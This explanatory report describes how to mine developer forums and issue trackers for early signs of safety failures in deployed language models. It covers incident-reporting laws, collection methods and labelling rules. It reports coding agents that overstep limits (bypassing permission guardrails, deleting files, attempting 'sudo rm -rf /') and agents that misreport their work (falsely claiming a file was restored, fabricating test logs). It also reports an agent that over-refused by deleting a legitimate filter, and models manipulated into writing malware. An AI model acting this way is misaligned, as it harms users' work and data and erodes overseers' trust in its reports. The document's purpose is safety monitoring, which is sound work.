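# Mining developer forums for early warning of safety failures in deployed language models

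## What developer forums record and how formal incident reports work

Forum monitoring for AI safety means collecting software developers' public posts about problems with language models and searching them for harms that nobody has yet reported officially. Developers build language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text, into customer-service tools, search engines and programming assistants. When something goes wrong, they often ask about it on question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, on forums run by the companies that sell the models, or in the issue trackers of GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A few of these posts concern safety, such as a report of a chatbot revealing another customer's data.

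Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that tests before release cannot anticipate every failure. Automatic monitoring after release has gaps too. They cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Those people may not have posted publicly, so the figure supports the value of human reporting in general but is only indirect evidence for the value of forums.

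### Models, agents and guardrails

Most developers access large models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on the servers of the provider, the company that operates it. The developer's program sends instructions together with the user's text, then displays, stores or acts on the model's answer. The provider can change the model or the filters around it at any time, so a product can start to misbehave overnight without any change to its own code.

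A deployed model is one in real use, whether through an API, an app or a coding agent. An agent is a program that lets a model take actions as well as answer questions. The model outputs a command, such as an instruction to open a file or run a test, and the surrounding software executes it and returns the result. This repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. A coding agent works this way on a programmer's own files, so its mistakes can leave altered files and a command history, which a wrong answer in a chat window does not.

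A guardrail is a refusal rule, filter or permission limit meant to stop a model from doing harm. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists several kinds in a passage on sexual imagery, including refusal training, output controls, content filters and usage restrictions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes coding agents that got round a guardrail against deleting files, causing users to lose important files. A guardrail can also wrongly block a legitimate question, such as a nurse asking which dose of a drug is dangerous. Both are safety-relevant failures, a term that also covers unexpected harmful behaviour and misuse, but not ordinary crashes or billing errors.

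### What a post contains

A Stack Overflow record holds the text of the post, its creation date, a marker for question or answer, the author's ID, a view count, tags the author chose, and links between each question and its answers. A GitHub issue has a title, a description, labels, a thread of comments, and a status of open or closed. Authors often paste in a log, the machine's record of commands and messages, or part of their exchange with the model. The replies can matter as much as the post, since another developer may confirm the problem or the author may discover their own mistake.

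People write these posts to get help. Papoutsoglou, Wachs and Kapitsaki (2021) observe that Stack Overflow questions and GitHub issues focus on technical details. In a typical post from Stack Overflow's early years, a programmer whose C++ code will not compile asks whether the mistake is obvious or related to the underlying mainframe system. Someone whose agent has just deleted a folder may well write the same way, asking which setting was wrong and never using the word "safety".

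That C++ post appears in the study on which the method is largely based. *What are developers talking about* (Barua, Thomas and Hassan, 2014) applied a topic model, an algorithm that groups texts by the words or meanings they share, to 3,474,987 Stack Overflow posts from July 2008 to September 2010. The researchers used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which finds words that tend to occur in the same posts. Each topic is a set of probabilities over words, and each post is a mixture of topics. One topic had "query", "table", "sql" and "row" among its most probable words, and the researchers labelled it "SQL" by hand. After trying various numbers of topics, they chose 40 to capture broad trends.

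Barua and colleagues wanted to know what developers discuss, whether questions on one topic draw answers on another, and how interest in a technology changes over time. They expected toolmakers, product managers and publishers of technical books to use the results. Later studies also examined what developers find hard. *Identification of mobile development issues using semantic topic modeling of Stack Overflow* sorted mobile developers' questions into 36 topics and identified the most popular and the most difficult.

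A topic model is still needed even though the site has its own tags, because users invent tags freely. One person writes "iphone api" where another writes "iphone sdk". Barua and colleagues counted about 1,097 new tags a month, while 4% of all tags covered 90% of the questions. The problem is worse for safety, because a failure that nobody has named yet has no tag.

Safety monitoring is a later use of the method, and the method doesn't fully suit it. The original researchers discarded every code snippet as noise, but in a post about a language model, the pasted block may be the log of what the model did. A market analyst can also ignore a subject that comes up five times in three million posts, but those five may be the posts a safety monitor is meant to find.

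### The formal channels

A formal incident report is an entry in an incident database, a legally required notification, or an account that the provider publishes.

The two most relevant databases define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and covers alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment. The AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, scans reputable news media. Its definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues, requires actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property. An agent that tries to wipe a company's database but is blocked by a permission limit could therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

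Both databases depend heavily on the press. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect this to favour novel or emotive stories over technical ones, and note that an entry can take days, weeks or months to appear. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that the independent databases lack support from industry and government and often lack the detail needed to learn from an incident.

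The legal duties are newer, and only some of them have practical force in December 2026. The European Union's AI Act contains two. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes remote biometric identification, to report any serious incident. This means a malfunction or other event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision, gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date, but a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already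 under EU safety law. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little to apply to before December 2027.

The other European duty already binds companies. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters of the voluntary code that explains how to comply say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under this duty.

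In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports. It binds developers of frontier models, the largest ones by computing power, and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, with death or injury as the result
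- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model against its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Only the last of these does not require actual harm. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition but takes effect on 1 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) confirms. It will apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The statute's threshold for a catastrophe is more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

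| Duty | Whom it binds | Deadline for the first report | Position in December 2026 | Source for the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days (infrastructure, widespread infringement), 10 days (death), 15 days (other) | Little practical effect before December 2027 | Future of Life Institute |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code sets 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm | In force | act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* |
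| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force | Sidhu and colleagues |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 | Bot Mutiny |

These deadlines are shorter than the months that a database entry can take, but they do not limit the time between a failure and its report. Under Article 73, the period starts when the provider or the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident, which can be long after the failure began. The reporting thresholds are also high. A coding agent that erases one small firm's files is unlikely to meet California's definition, so the only formal report may be a database entry or a statement by the provider, and often there may be none.

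Outsiders will not see many of the legal notifications either. Bot Mutiny reports that New York's are exempt from the state's public records law, and the European code provides for confidential treatment of what companies send to the AI Office. In practice, researchers can compare forum posts only with published formal reports, which can exaggerate how early the forum posts were.

### The sequence of dates and lead time

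To say that a forum gave early warning, one has to say earlier than what, and counted from when. Five dates matter:

1. The failure begins: the deployed model first produces the harmful behaviour in real use.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone posts about it in public.
4. A monitor could raise an alarm, because the posts available by then satisfy the rule it uses.
5. The first formal incident report appears.

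Lead time is the number of days from the monitor's alert to the incident database's entry. Suppose an update to a coding agent on 1 March makes it delete files. A user notices on 4 March and posts about it on 6 March. The monitor issues an alert when five similar posts appear within a week, and the fifth appears on 13 March. An incident database adds an entry on 27 March, so the lead time is 14 days. Counting from the first post would give 21 days, but on 6 March that post was one complaint among thousands, recognizable as a warning only in hindsight. If the rule had not been met until 30 March, the lead time would have been minus three days.

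On 13 March the monitor has a signal, meaning a rise in posts or a new group of posts that deserves investigation but is not yet a confirmed failure.

The first date is usually the hardest to establish. The European Commission's reporting template has separate entries for the start, end and detection of an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it does not formally define them. Their paper also leaves open whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or several. The answer can change the lead time, because a report of the first occurrence may predate every post about the second.

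Forum posts can also lead to formal reports. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the European code must watch outside sources such as media reports and incident databases, and must let users and other developers report incidents to them. A provider may learn of a failure from a forum and then notify the authorities. A monitor that alerts the provider quickly could therefore cause the formal report to be filed earlier, which would shorten the monitor's measured lead time.

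### Earliness and representativeness

Supporters of forum monitoring can make two claims. The first is that lead time is usually positive and long enough for someone to act. The second is that the failures reported most often on forums are also common in real use.

How well forum posts represent actual failures depends on two quantities that cannot be determined from the number of posts alone. The first is exposure, the amount of model use in which a failure could have occurred. The second is posting probability, the chance that a failure of a given kind leads to a public post that the monitor can collect. The expected number of posts is exposure times the failure rate per unit of use times posting probability, so a high value of any of the three can produce a large count.

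A forum monitor can detect failures early and still give misleading counts of how common they are. Suppose a coding agent deletes files 1,000 times in a month, and a medical chatbot gives a dangerous dose equally often. Programmers post about one deletion in 50, which makes 20 posts. Patients seldom visit developer forums, so only one bad dose in 1,000 leads to a post there. The monitor raises an alarm about the deletions two weeks before any database lists them, but anyone who reads its counts as frequencies will wrongly conclude that deletions are twenty times as common as dangerous doses. The reverse can also happen. If both groups post about one failure in 50, but only after a newspaper has covered the story and the databases have recorded it, the monitor correctly shows the two failures as equally common, with 20 posts each, but its alarm comes too late to warn anyone.

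## Choosing forums and collecting posts

A monitor can only detect failures that people describe on the sites it collects from. Much of the research on developers' questions has used Stack Overflow, because its archive is large, public and easy to download. Few people still post there, so anyone starting a monitor in 2026 has to decide whether to include the site.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

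KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German article that uses data from Stack Overflow's public query tool, the Data Explorer, reports that people asked 969 questions on the site in September 2026. That was down from 109,120 in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and from a peak of 207,169 in March 2014. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives yearly totals of 1,336,266 for 2022, 398,648 for 2024 and 108,981 for 2025.

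*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how much of the early fall in Stack Overflow posts ChatGPT caused. The researchers compared Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese users, whose countries had no official access to ChatGPT, and two were for mathematics, which the early model was poor at. The researchers subtracted the change on these sites from the change on Stack Overflow to cancel out anything that affected all five. Posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites after six months, and by 15% on average over the period. The researchers treat the 25% as a lower bound because ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the comparison sites too.

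Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that this method also counts any other change that affected only Stack Overflow. They point to another study of the site, whose estimate of the average fall rose from 2.6% in an earlier version to 14%. When they ran their own Reddit analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found "effects" as large as the published ones, which can only have come from communities following different trends. This Reddit test does not refute the Stack Overflow estimate, but other causes clearly contributed to the decline. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, notes that the decline began long before ChatGPT and that a moderators' strike in 2023 disrupted the series again.

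The 25% estimate covers only the first six months. Questions have since fallen to 969 a month, 99% below their November 2022 level. Whatever the cause, that is about 32 a day across all programming topics.

The remaining questions are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI classifier to grade a sample of 54,600 questions. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The share of questions with the tag for OpenAI's API grew from 0.008% to 0.150%, but at that share only one or two of the 969 questions from September 2026 would have the tag.

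Posts may also carry more evidence than before. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports error traces in 15.1% of questions after 2022 on Stack Overflow's sister site for Ethereum, a blockchain platform, up from 10.2% earlier. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study in which Stack Overflow questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's launch, while questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. This shift towards novel questions helps early warning because new kinds of failure are more likely to appear in them.

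However, fewer people may be left to confirm or correct what a poster reports. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues saw similar declines among novices and experts. But The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors in which high-reputation users were leaving at an accelerating rate. On the Ethereum site, the median wait for a first answer grew from 3.35 to 12.83 hours.

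Stack Overflow's management disputes that the site is dying. A senior vice-president quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) concedes that 64% of surveyed developers visit less often for simple questions, but adds that developers report asking more advanced ones and checking AI-generated answers there. The company has launched a trial service where AI agents exchange solutions, so a monitor that collects posts from it should separate agents' posts from people's.

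Stack Overflow's main site is now too small for live monitoring. Its archive is still useful for testing a method on past failures, although *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) warns that the site's remaining users may become increasingly expert and unrepresentative.

### The other venues

The OpenAI Developer Forum serves anyone who uses the company's products. *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) covers 29,057 posts and records of 722,389 users collected by June 2024, so most registered users had probably never posted. A post has a title, category, tags and description, and often a piece of code. Replies that could confirm a report come slowly. In the study, 54% of questions drew fewer than three replies, 8.98% had an accepted answer, and the average wait for a first reply was at least 147 hours.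 The forum does contain serious reports. In a September 2025 topic, a user reported that the coding model gpt-5-codex had tried to run "sudo rm -rf /", a command meant to erase everything on a computer, without any reason in the task.

On GitHub, users of a tool write to its maintainers. Their issues often name the tool's version and include a log, which makes them the best source on coding agents. GitHub also covers models from many companies. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on issues about models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini and found many of the same difficulties. *Coding Alone?*, a large study that followed individual developers over time, found that their public participation on GitHub had weakened relative to how much work they produced. The number of issues could therefore stay steady even as failures increase.

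Hugging Face is a site where companies and researchers publish models for others to download. Each model has its own discussion page, so a reader can tell which model a complaint concerns. Posters usually run the model themselves and sometimes modify it, so a missing guardrail may be the result of their own changes. The site has little on models that providers offer only through an API.

Reddit and X reach people who do not program. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit advice communities, including ones for technical support and medical questions, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. They also report that *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found no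 decline in Reddit's developer communities. Posts on X are short and often consist of a screenshot, which is easy to forge and seldom shows what the user typed earlier.

Forums differ more in their access rules than in their posts. Stack Overflow's text has a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse if the user credits the author and shares any adaptation on the same terms. heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* reports that since July 2024 the company has also required anyone who downloads the complete data dump to agree to use it only for projects that do not include training a large language model. A team that fine-tunes such a model to sort posts would probably break that agreement. Downloading the dump also requires a login, as the programmer Mendhak shows. Its contents need checking because the June 2025 edition contained bogus entries inserted as watermarks,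 according to volunteers' notes to the December 2025 edition, catalogued under Stack Exchange (2026).

Reddit and X began charging for heavy use of their APIs in 2023. Ibrahim and Zaki took their Reddit data from Arctic Shift, an independent archive. In June 2025, Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic, alleging that it had trained on Reddit data without permission. A public API or archive does not by itself give permission to store or republish posts, so the operator of a monitor should read each site's current terms and save a dated copy before collecting posts.

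| Venue | Who posts | Evidence in a typical post | Activity | Access and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Programmers, increasingly with advanced questions | Code, error messages, answers, votes | 969 questions in September 2026 | Reuse with credit; dump needs a login and a promise not to train a language model |
| OpenAI Developer Forum | Developers and other customers of OpenAI | Description, often code; few accepted answers | 29,057 posts in four sections by June 2024 | Publicly readable; check terms before crawling |
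| GitHub issues | Users and maintainers of one tool | Version number, log, discussion, open or closed status | Participation weaker relative to developers' output | Public API; check terms on storage |
| Hugging Face discussions | People who run downloadable models | Exact model, settings, error messages | Varies greatly between models | Public API; check terms and the model's page |
| Reddit | General public and developers | Narrative, screenshots, replies | No measurable fall in advice communities just after ChatGPT | Charges for heavy API use; independent archive |
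| X | General public, developers, journalists | Short text, screenshots | Very large, mostly unrelated to AI failures | Charges for API use |

The best places for a new monitor to start are the issue trackers of the main coding agents and the providers' own forums, where almost every post concerns a language model and many include a log. Reddit is worth adding for harms to people outside software, though its posts need much more sorting.

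### Selecting posts by tag

On a site that covers all of programming, the collector first has to find the posts about language models. Alam, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Challenges on Large Language Models*, did this on Stack Overflow with a method that earlier studies had also used. They began with the 1,693 posts that carried the tag "large-language-model" on 14 September 2024. They then listed every other tag on those posts and calculated two ratios for each:

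- tag relevance = posts with both the candidate tag and "large-language-model" ÷ all posts with the candidate tag
- tag significance = posts with both tags ÷ 1,693

The tag "langchain", which refers to a toolkit for building applications on language models, appeared on about 544 of the 1,693 posts, so its significance was 32.13%. Those 544 were about a quarter of all posts with the tag, so its relevance was 24.98%. The significance threshold is meant to exclude rarely used tags. For example, only three posts on the whole site had the tag "mamba-ssm", and one of them also had "large-language-model", so its relevance was 33.3% but its significance was only 0.06%.

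Three people read random posts from tags with different relevance and significance values and agreed to accept tags above 11% relevance and 0.11% significance. The significance threshold removes only tags with a single shared post, since two shared posts out of 1,693 make 0.118%. The researchers did not apply the relevance threshold strictly, as their final list includes "semantic-kernel" at 10.26% and "text-chunking" at 10.81%. Many people who ask about a language model never add the general tag, so the other 89% of posts under a tag with 11% relevance may still be on the subject. Using 50 tags chosen this way and one added by hand, the researchers collected 8,593 posts, five times the number they started with.

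Alam and colleagues added one tag by hand, "openai", because of the company's importance to the field. When they sorted the posts into topics, one group of 606 posts, or 7% of the collection, had keywords such as "gym", "reward", "game" and "reinforcement". In one post, a developer could not load the video game Breakout. These posts concern OpenAI Gym, a toolkit of simulated games and tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Gym does not require a language model. Alam and colleagues do not report which tag each post came through, but these probably came through "openai", since none of the other 50 tags is about reinforcement learning. They named the group "Environment Management" and discussed it as one of the challenges of language-model development.

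The mistake would harm a safety monitor more than one would expect from the 7% figure, because Gym posts are full of "agents" that take unexpected "actions" in an "environment". A search for misbehaving coding agents would therefore return posts about programs that play Atari games badly.

Reading a small sample would probably have exposed the problem. If one post in ten under a tag is about something else, a random sample of 30 will include at least one such post 96% of the time. The collector should read a sample like this for every tag, especially those chosen by hand. They should also record which tag or search each post came from, so that they can remove a bad tag's posts without rebuilding the collection.

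Tags can also miss relevant posts. In a March 2026 copy of the topics tagged "safety" on OpenAI's forum, only 17 are dated 2025. Many of these are essays or general questions, such as whether AI agents could protect people from too much marketing. The gpt-5-codex report is included only because its author happened to choose that tag. When a whole forum is about language models, collecting every post and searching the text is safer.

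### What exclusions remove

Chen and colleagues selected posts by forum section, keeping "API", "Prompting", "GPT builders" (for people making customised versions of ChatGPT) and "ChatGPT". They dropped "Community", "Announcements", "Documentation" and "Forum feedback" because posts there rarely discussed developers' difficulties. They then drew a random sample of 2,364 posts and labelled some "Unrelated", including login and account problems, tips for users, and project ideas.

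These choices suited a study of what developers find hard, but a safety monitor that copied them would miss relevant posts. Someone locked out of an account may have triggered a guardrail that flagged a legitimate request as abuse. A ChatGPT user who received dangerous advice is reporting a safety-relevant failure, even though it isn't a developer's problem. A list of sections fixed in 2024 also leaves out any the forum has opened since.

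Exclusions also change percentages. Chen and colleagues found that 22.9% of the challenges concerned APIs, but this is a share of the posts that remained after both steps, not of all forum posts. A monitor should keep excluded posts in a separate file, with the reason for each exclusion, so that someone can recover them if the definition of a relevant post changes.

### Snapshots, versions and privacy

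Authors edit or delete posts after publication, and moderators close or remove them. Three counts of the questions asked on Stack Overflow in December 2025 differ: Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gave 3,862, PPC Land gave 3,314 in August 2026, and KIberblick gave 4,166 that October. Deletions can explain the fall, because the Data Explorer omits deleted questions, but not the later rise. Anyone who collects the posts only once will miss such shifts and may mistake one for a change in the number of failures.

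Developers can edit their posts, so the monitor should save a copy of each post soon after it appears and again at fixed intervals, for instance after a day, a week and a month. Each copy needs a collection time, and later copies must not overwrite earlier ones. This matters most when someone tests the monitor on past events. Suppose a developer writes "my agent did something odd" on Monday and adds "it deleted my database" on Friday, after reading a news story about the same fault. A test that uses the final text would wrongly credit the monitor with recognising the failure on Monday.

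Each record should also include the time of posting and, separately, the time of the failure if the author gives it. It should give the model's name exactly as the author wrote it, along with the version of the app or agent. Providers can change a model without changing the name that customers see, so the date may be the only clue to which version failed. If the author names no version, the field should stay empty, because guessing the newest release would make that release look worse than it is.

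Public posts can still expose the people who wrote them. A pasted log may contain passwords, a customer's name or part of a medical conversation. Chen and colleagues collected usernames and registration dates to chart the forum's growth, but a safety monitor seldom needs either. Ibrahim and Zaki never requested authors' names and dropped deleted posts. For each text they analysed, they kept only the community, its group, the month, the length and a score. They also chose not to track individual accounts, because their sample included communities for grieving people and survivors of abuse.

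A monitor cannot go quite so far, because it has to distinguish five complaints by one person from complaints by five people. It can replace each username with a code, store the key separately, and strip passwords and personal details from logs before saving them. When an author deletes a post, the monitor can keep a record of the failure, its date and its category, and erase the text once any investigation is over.

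Quoting posts in published results can identify their authors, because anyone can paste a quoted sentence into a search engine. Stack Overflow's licence also requires anyone who quotes a post to credit its author. The monitor can largely avoid both problems by publishing counts and summaries in its own words.

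## Labelling safety-relevant posts and filtering out the rest

Most posts that a monitor collects describe ordinary problems, such as a request that times out. A program usually flags the few that may concern safety, and people then read those. The program and the readers need the same written rules. Otherwise, a rise in the number of posts labelled safety-relevant may only mean that a new reader defines harm more broadly than the last one did.

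### Labelling rules

A post qualifies for a safety label only if it reports something that a model or guardrail did. General worries about AI and requests for new safety features do not qualify. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of coding agents' failures reported on GitHub, excluded such requests even when users presented them as safety concerns.

The event must also have caused harm or come close to it. Harm includes lost files or money, exposed private data, weakened security, a broken live service, and false information that could be dangerous to rely on. Near misses count because they give the same warning as actual harm. Wrongly blocked requests count too, even if the user lost only time.

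| Label | Apply it when | Do not apply it when |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected harmful behaviour | In ordinary use, the model does or writes something harmful that nobody asked for | The output is merely poor, or the code fails before anyone relies on it |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses a model to harm others | A tester only shows that misuse would be possible |
| Guardrail failed to stop harm | The model got past a refusal rule, filter or permission limit | The user had only asked the model not to do something |
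| Guardrail blocked wrongly | A refusal rule, filter or permission limit stopped a legitimate request | The request failed because of an expired key or a usage quota |
| Ordinary bug | A crash, timeout, billing error or wrong setting did no harm of the kinds above | The same fault exposed data or destroyed work |

A post can have several safety labels, because one session with an agent can go wrong in several ways.

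Labelling should distinguish instructions from guardrails. If a user types "don't touch the database", only the model's compliance protects the database. If the user removes the agent's permission to write to it, the surrounding software enforces the limit. Al Hasan and Biswas also make this distinction, using "constraint violation" for ignoring an explicit instruction and "authorization bypass" for getting around access controls, lists of forbidden commands or permission boundaries.

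Labels should describe what happened but not why, since a reader can seldom tell the cause. Al Hasan and Biswas label an issue "deception" when the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and they make no claim about intent. They also tried to locate the fault in 15 issues, and attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it, a result they call preliminary. Severity and strength of evidence belong in separate fields, so that a frightening but undocumented story gets the same label as a documented one but a lower evidence grade.

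### Four posts and their labels

Issue 8549 in the tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, dates from 30 September 2025. The user had asked the agent to patch a live web service and told it to add new code without modifying existing code. According to the user, the agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the user objected, the agent claimed to have restored the file, although the changes were still there. It also added a library without checking that the hosting platform supported it, then pushed the code before the user had verified it, and the service crashed.

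The post gets the label "unexpected harmful behaviour" because of the forbidden change, the false claim and the unverified push. The guardrail label does not apply because only an instruction protected the file. The unsuitable library would have been an ordinary bug if a test had caught it. A labeller who read only the post's error message, about an undefined component called DOMParser, would probably have filed the whole issue as an ordinary bug.

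Issue 7525 in the same tracker needs both guardrail labels because a rule against offensive content blocked legitimate work and the permission prompt failed to stop a deletion. A developer was writing a filter to block offensive usernames, so the code contained a list of offensive words. Claude Code treated the list as offensive content and deleted the code, even though the developer had chosen "No" when asked to approve the change.

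*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a post reporting that people could manipulate models into writing malicious programs, including keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types, and ransomware. If the model was supposed to refuse, the label is "guardrail failed to stop harm". The misuse label applies only if someone used such a program or tried to.

The last post is about an ordinary bug. In May 2023, a developer on OpenAI's forum kept getting a "gateway timeout" error from the API during a long-running job. In Chen and colleagues' copy of the thread, someone replied that an intermediate network service cut off requests after 100 seconds, and suggested receiving the answer in pieces.

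Some posts remain unclear after several readings. Nguyen and colleagues mention developers who received text from Meta's Llama 3.3 that might have belonged to other users. The text could have been a leak or something the model made up. A possible leak deserves investigation, so the labeller should choose the label "unexpected harmful behaviour" and record the cause as unknown.

Before anyone uses the rules on the full collection, two people should label the same sample independently and compare results. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when relevant posts are rare. If two people each pick 3% of posts at random, they will agree on about 94% of them, nearly always because both said "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

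kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two random labellers would score 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. Disagreements are also the best guide to which rules need rewriting.

### How rare the relevant posts are

The base rate, the share of collected posts that are truly safety-relevant, largely determines how much reading a monitor requires. Suppose a filter catches 90% of relevant posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. At a base rate of 3%, 1,000 posts include 30 relevant ones. The filter flags 27 of them along with about 49 others, so about 36% of the flagged posts are relevant. At a base rate of 1.5%, about 22% would be.

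Two studies of developers' difficulties categorised posts by subject rather than by whether anything failed, so their figures are not base rates for safety failures. Chen and colleagues classified 1.5% of challenges under security and privacy, and Alam and colleagues assigned about 3.6% of OpenAI forum posts to a topic on ethics and best practice. A developer can ask a security question, such as where to store a password, or an ethical one, such as whether to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, when no model has failed.

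The same categories also leave out real failures. One developer in the forum study had built a chatbot to answer questions about schools. When asked about a particular student's curriculum, the chatbot picked a random school's curriculum and said the student went there. Chen and colleagues filed this under integration with custom applications, although a false statement about an individual may be a safety-relevant failure. Adding the two percentages, or choosing the larger one to be cautious, would not correct either problem.

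Al Hasan and Biswas give a closer estimate for coding agents. They confirmed safety failures in 3.3% of the GitHub issues they collected. The true rate in those trackers is probably higher, because their filter missed an unknown number of failures.

### Three models and three readers

Al Hasan and Biswas began with 19 systems and dropped six agent frameworks because their issue trackers mostly concerned interface bugs, local setup errors and API problems. This probably raised the share of safety-relevant issues in the sample. The remaining 13 repositories, including those for Claude Code and Meta's Code Llama, contained 16,586 issues.

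Three open-weight language models then classified the issues, and a majority vote selected 789 of them. The first author and two other annotators read these and rejected setup errors, disguised feature requests and bugs with no practical effect. That left 547 confirmed failures, about 69% of the models' selections.

The researchers don't report checking any of the 15,797 issues that the models rejected. If one in 100 of those described a real failure, the models missed 158 and their recall was 78%. If one in 20 did, they missed 790 and their recall was 41%. The researchers acknowledge that their process favours precision over recall and may underrepresent poorly documented incidents. It could therefore miss the earliest posts about a new failure, written before anyone understands what happened.

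They sorted the failures into 33 risk types and allowed several per issue, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The last column maps some of these types to this monitor's labels.

| Risk type | Issues | Share of the 547 | Label under the rules above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating a constraint or instruction | 221 | 40.4% | Unexpected harmful behaviour |
| Destructive operations, such as deleting files | 134 | 24.5% | Unexpected harmful behaviour |
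| Authorization bypass | 100 | 18.3% | Guardrail failed to stop harm |
| Forgetting the state of the project or earlier constraints | 89 | 16.3% | Unexpected harmful behaviour |
| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | Unexpected harmful behaviour |
| Fabrication of evidence, such as a fake test log | 53 | 9.7% | Unexpected harmful behaviour |
| Leaking passwords or other secrets | 44 | 8.0% | Unexpected harmful behaviour |
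| False refusal | 12 | 2.2% | Guardrail blocked wrongly |

More than 65% of the failures happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. System degradation followed in 75.1% of cases, data loss in 31.1% and a security breach in 18.5%.

The annotators also scored the severity of each failure from 1 to 5. A score of 5, "critical", means immediate and irreversible harm, and 4, "high", means severe harm that takes extensive manual work to repair. They rated 150 failures critical and 176 high, together almost 60% of all failures. In one critical case, an agent set up an enterprise-grade database for 35 megabytes of data. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. A labeller working quickly might have dismissed that post as a billing complaint.

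The researchers note that issue trackers favour visible, severe failures, so the 60% probably overstates how severe agents' failures are in general.

Annotators agreed very closely on which risk types fit an issue. After training on 100 issues, the two additional annotators labelled sets of 30 and 39, and their kappa scores against the first author's labels were 0.93 and 1.00. These scores do not measure whether different people would have picked the same 547 issues out of the 789, and a monitor's base rate depends on that selection.

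### Keywords and a trained classifier

A keyword search is the simplest filter, and Nguyen and colleagues measured how much it misses. They collected 205,667 discussions from Hugging Face and 2,022,955 posts from linked GitHub projects, after removing 86,421 posts by automated accounts. They searched for unambiguous terms such as "security", "vulnerability" and "CVE", the name of a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Only about 1% of posts contained one, and some of those were irrelevant, such as a post in which a user asked about running a model and pasted in a log containing the word "vulnerabilities".

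The researchers hand-labelled 723 of the posts that contained keywords and used them to fine-tune distilBERT, a small language model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a specific task. They then used the fine-tuned model as a classifier to look for security posts among those without keywords, and the proportion judged security-related rose from 1% to 14%. Together with the hand-labelled posts, this gave 312,868 security discussions.

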